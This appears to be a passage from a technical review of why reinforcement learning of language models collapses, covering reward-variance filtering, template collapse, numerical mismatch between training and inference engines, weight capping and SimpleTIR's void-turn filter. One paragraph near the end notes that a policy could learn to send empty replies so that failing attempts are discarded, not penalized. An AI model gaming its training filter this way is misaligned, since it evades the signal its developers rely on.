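Variety is the standard deviation of the rewards for rollouts from the same starting point. The size of the gradient measures how strongly a batch changes the model's parameters, and runs rarely recovered after it spiked. On Frozen Lake, variety fell 50 steps before the collapse, but on Sokoban it gave no such warning. A fall in variety also doesn't always signal collapse, because rewards become alike when the policy succeeds nearly every time. The Frozen Lake policy was close to its best performance when its variety fell.

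To prevent the collapse, Wang and colleagues trained only on the starting points whose rewards varied most. With PPO, keeping the top 75% delayed the collapse on Frozen Lake from about step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it for the rest of the run. This filtering helped GRPO less.

### Different wording, same reasoning

A year later, much of the same team described a kind of collapse that the usual measure of variety misses. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, split the entropy of the model's reasoning $Z$ into two parts:

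$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$X$ is everything the model has read before it reasons, and $Z$ is its reasoning. $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how varied the reasoning is for one input, and the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. A travel assistant might phrase "I should weigh the options carefully" in twenty ways and use them for every traveller, whatever the budget. $H(Z \mid X)$ would then be high and $I(X;Z)$ close to zero, which the team calls template collapse.

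One way to detect reasoning that ignores its prompt is to compute how probable the policy finds a piece of reasoning after each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning responds to its prompt, that prompt should usually give it the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores its prompt is matched to the right one only 1.6% of the time. This measure fell before task success did. Its best version had a correlation of 0.39 with success across runs, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for measures of entropy, so it is a better warning sign than entropy but still a modest one.

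*RAGEN-2* also explains why groups without reward variance can do harm, although they contribute nothing to the reward-driven update. Many training setups include a drift penalty and a bonus for varied output, and these push equally hard on every prompt. The push from the reward, by contrast, can't exceed a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards:

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert \le C\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

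When the rewards barely differ, most of the update is unrelated to the task. To test this, the team ranked Sokoban prompts by reward variance and trained a separate policy on each quarter. Success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, in order from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest.

The newer filter keeps the prompts that account for 90% of the total variance, so the number of prompts varies from step to step. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake. Scores hardly changed on two mathematics tasks where the model was already above 90%. With GRPO, the filter lowered the Frozen Lake score by 3 points.

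Filtering works badly when luck causes most of the variety. The filter's advantage on Frozen Lake disappeared when the researchers made the ice much more slippery. A simulated user adds similar luck, for instance by mentioning the budget early in only some rollouts, and the filter will favour prompts where this happens. *RAGEN-2* covers games, mathematics, search, shopping and programming, so it doesn't show how serious this would be in a conversation.

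### Two programs, one policy

Most training systems run the policy in two programs. An inference engine generates the rollouts quickly, and a training engine recomputes the probability of each token to find the gradient. Both load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders, and rounding can make the results differ. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a very coarse 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2. Training normally uses much more precise numbers, so the two engines compute only slightly different probabilities for most tokens.

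Slight disagreements can still add up. Let $k_t$ be the training engine's probability for token $t$ divided by the inference engine's. The ratio for the whole text is the product of all the $k_t$. If each is 1.001, then

$$1.001^{1{,}000} \approx 2.7, \qquad 1.001^{10{,}000} \approx 22{,}000$$

Twenty replies of 500 tokens are enough to reach the second figure. This calculation assumes that every error goes in the same direction. If the directions were random, the errors would mostly cancel, and the ratio after 10,000 tokens would typically be off by only about 10%.

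*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of this mismatch with VeXact, an inference engine that reproduces the training engine's probabilities exactly. The experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with an ordinary inference engine and with VeXact. With the ordinary engine, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward kept rising to 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534. Nothing else differed between the runs, so the mismatch caused the collapse.

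Practitioners often watch for collapse by tracking the average distance between the old and new policies. But in a GRPO run with a smaller model, this distance stayed close to normal for about 700 steps while the reward fell from 0.87 to roughly 0.40.

The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a small rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses, and the training and inference engines may then produce very different outputs.

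### How a rounding error turns into drift

The example of a reply that opens with "Sure" or "Of course" shows how the error can build up. Suppose the training engine gives each opening a probability of 0.50, but the inference engine gives "Sure" 0.51. Every conversation earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. "Sure" moves the parameter by +0.5 and "Of course" by −0.5, so the average movement is

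$$0.51 \times 0.5 - 0.49 \times 0.5 = +0.01$$

If the training and inference engines computed the same probabilities, the probability of "Sure" would not change. Instead, each update makes "Sure" slightly more likely. The software then copies the new parameters into the inference engine, which adds its error again, and the next update makes "Sure" more likely still.

In general, with $p_v$ as the training engine's probability for token $v$ and $q_v$ as the inference engine's, Marek and Ryabinin write the average update as

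$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar s + \mathrm{Cov}_q(R, s), \qquad \bar s = \sum_v q_v\,\nabla_\theta \log p_v$$

where $s$ is the gradient direction for the sampled token. The covariance links tokens to rewards and carries the useful signal. The first term is the drift. GRPO's baseline reduces it but doesn't remove it, because partway through a conversation the policy may already be likely to succeed or fail, and the expected advantage from that point on is then not zero.

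Their remedy, score centering, subtracts $\bar s$ from each token's direction. They tested it by running the inference engine of a 30-billion-parameter model at increasingly coarse numerical precision. With a common 8-bit format, training was stable for 800 steps even without a correction. With a coarser setting, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% accuracy on the training problems. With the coarsest setting, score centering reached 30%, the next best method 12%, and all the others less than 5%. Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch this severe because the methods took too long to show differences under milder ones. They argue that a mild mismatch does the same damage over a longer run, which would explain why some teams see collapse and others don't.

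### Do the corrections work?

The usual correction multiplies each token's update by $k_t$, its importance weight. This removes the drift on average, but a few tokens with huge weights can dominate the update. For a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that the error bound was more than twenty times as large with exact weights as with no weights. Developers therefore cap the weights, often at a fixed value such as 2.

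Yu and colleagues prefer a cap that depends on the token's probability $p_t$:

$$\min\left(k_t,\ 1+\lambda(1-p_t)\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the cap is 1.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 1.9 for one with a probability of 0.1. The same disagreement between the engines changes the ratio much more for an unlikely token, so a fixed cap mainly affects unlikely tokens. The version with this variable cap had the best average on five mathematics tests for all three models tested.

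Other experiments cast doubt on importance weighting as a correction. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that collapsed around step 300. Most forms of importance weighting only postponed the collapse and then made it more complete. The only form that prevented it capped the weight of each token.

They also found that a learning rate ten times lower, which makes each parameter change smaller, kept the mismatch down. Rounding error alone wouldn't respond to the learning rate, so they conclude that training moves the model into regions where the two engines disagree more. Their schedule uses a sudden rise in reply length as a warning. In their runs, replies grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or more around step 100. The schedule then halves the learning rate at a regular interval, equal to 1.8 times the step number at which the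 rise occurred, until the rate reaches a tenth of its original value. This stabilized models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but the factor of 1.8 comes from experiments with the same family of models.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, where capped weights made runs collapse sooner. They trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least occasionally, so a stable run should approach 100% accuracy. They traced the instability to at most 0.5% of the updates, those that cut the probability of a token in a failed attempt by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates was enough to stabilize training.

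PPO's limit handles such cases badly because it applies to the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual limit of 0.8, although 19% of the total probability has moved. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 moves only 0.1% but gives a ratio of 100, far outside the limit. Qi and colleagues limit the change in probability instead, and their runs stayed stable. But in Marek and Ryabinin's tests with artificial noise in the inference engine, training with this method collapsed at about step 160, 80 or 20, depending on the amount of noise. Training with capped weights survived the smallest amount and collapsed at about steps 180 and 40 with the other two.

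Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each team combined with the cap. One of Qi and colleagues' capped runs had no limit on the size of updates, and another measured that limit from the training engine's probabilities instead of the inference engine's. In the VeXact experiments, capping came closest to the exact engine when training also discarded whole answers with a large total mismatch. The cap seems useful with other safeguards but unreliable by itself.

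These stability experiments all used single answers to mathematics problems. Training on conversations is likely to be less stable because they are usually longer, and Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of the number of tokens.

### Broken turns

In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found another cause of collapse in models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. A program's output can look unlike anything in the model's earlier training. After reading it, the model tends to choose less probable tokens. These become part of the history for the next turn and make the text stranger still, and in one example the fourth turn was nonsense.

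Improbable tokens can cause very large updates. PPO's limit is one-sided, so it doesn't restrain the update when a token in a failed attempt has become more likely. If the token's probability has risen from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio multiplies the update by 100. The gradient at the model's output also contains the factor

$$\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_j P(j)^2}$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of the chosen token and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. For a token with a probability of 0.95, this is about 0.05. For a token with a probability of 0.001, chosen when another had 0.9, it is about 1.34, or 27 times as large.

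Xue and colleagues noticed that bad attempts often contain a void turn, a reply with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. It may break off early or repeat itself. SimpleTIR leaves the whole attempt out of the update if any turn is void. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, the results in percent were:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.8 | 73.1 |
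| Ignore the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Ignore tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn but still train on the attempt | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Leave out attempts with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |

Training without Python reached 22.1% on AIME, and the unfiltered multi-turn run did no better. The fourth row shows that stopping the nonsense isn't enough. Training still penalizes the sound early turns of a failed attempt, which pushes the policy to stop using multiple turns altogether.

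SimpleTIR discards every attempt that includes a turn with neither code nor a final answer. This rule would work very badly in ordinary conversation, because it would discard any attempt in which the model asked a question such as "What's your budget?" Xue and colleagues warn that the rule may not carry over to other tasks. A version for dialogue could look for empty replies, messages that break off, or replies in which the model starts writing the user's part.

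On tasks it is likely to fail, a policy could also learn to send an empty reply so that the attempt is discarded instead of earning a negative reward. Cursor ran into the same problem with broken tool calls. SimpleTIR's steadily rising scores suggest that this wasn't a serious problem there, but developers should track how many attempts the filter removes.

### Which measures suit conversation?

The evidence for most of these measures comes from tasks without a user:

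| Measure | Games, tools and mathematics | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training first | Higher AIME score than SimpleTIR, but less varied reasoning | UserRL's models kept improving for longer |
| Keep prompts with varied rewards | Delayed or prevented collapse in games | No test in these studies |
| Use a critic | Delayed collapse in two games, but GRPO was steadier in a third | RLVER's best run and its collapsed run both had one |
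| Start with fewer turns | SimpleTIR stayed stable when the limit rose from 5 turns to 10 | RLAAR's scores improved, with a scripted user |
| Leave out broken attempts | More than doubled SimpleTIR's AIME score | No test in these studies |
| Correct the numerical mismatch | Worked in some mathematics runs and failed in others | No test in these studies |

Of the ways to prevent collapse, supervised training before reinforcement learning has the best evidence in dialogue. It teaches the policy to produce usable turns, so more attempts succeed and fewer break down. It can also narrow the range of approaches the policy tries. Xue and colleagues compared their 32-billion-parameter model with ReTool, which had a supervised start. ReTool scored 67.0% on AIME 2024 and their model scored 59.9%, although ReTool also began from a model specialized in mathematics. Among correct answers, their model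 built up the solution over several programs 46.5% of the time, compared with 18.9% for ReTool, and corrected errors more often.

A critic is less dependable. It helped in Bandit and Sokoban, where the chance of success is easier to estimate from the state. It did worse on the slippery-ice task, where outcomes depend more on luck, as they probably do in conversation.

Starting with short conversations takes little compute and leaves fewer tokens over which errors can build up and fewer turns in which the text can become strange. However, RLAAR's experiment measured final scores, not whether training collapsed.

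To adapt filtering by varied rewards to dialogue, developers could first measure how much of the variation comes from the simulated user. They could replay a conversation several times, keeping the model's replies fixed and letting only the user vary. If the rewards vary nearly as much as in ordinary rollouts, the filter would mostly select for differences in the user rather than in the model's replies.
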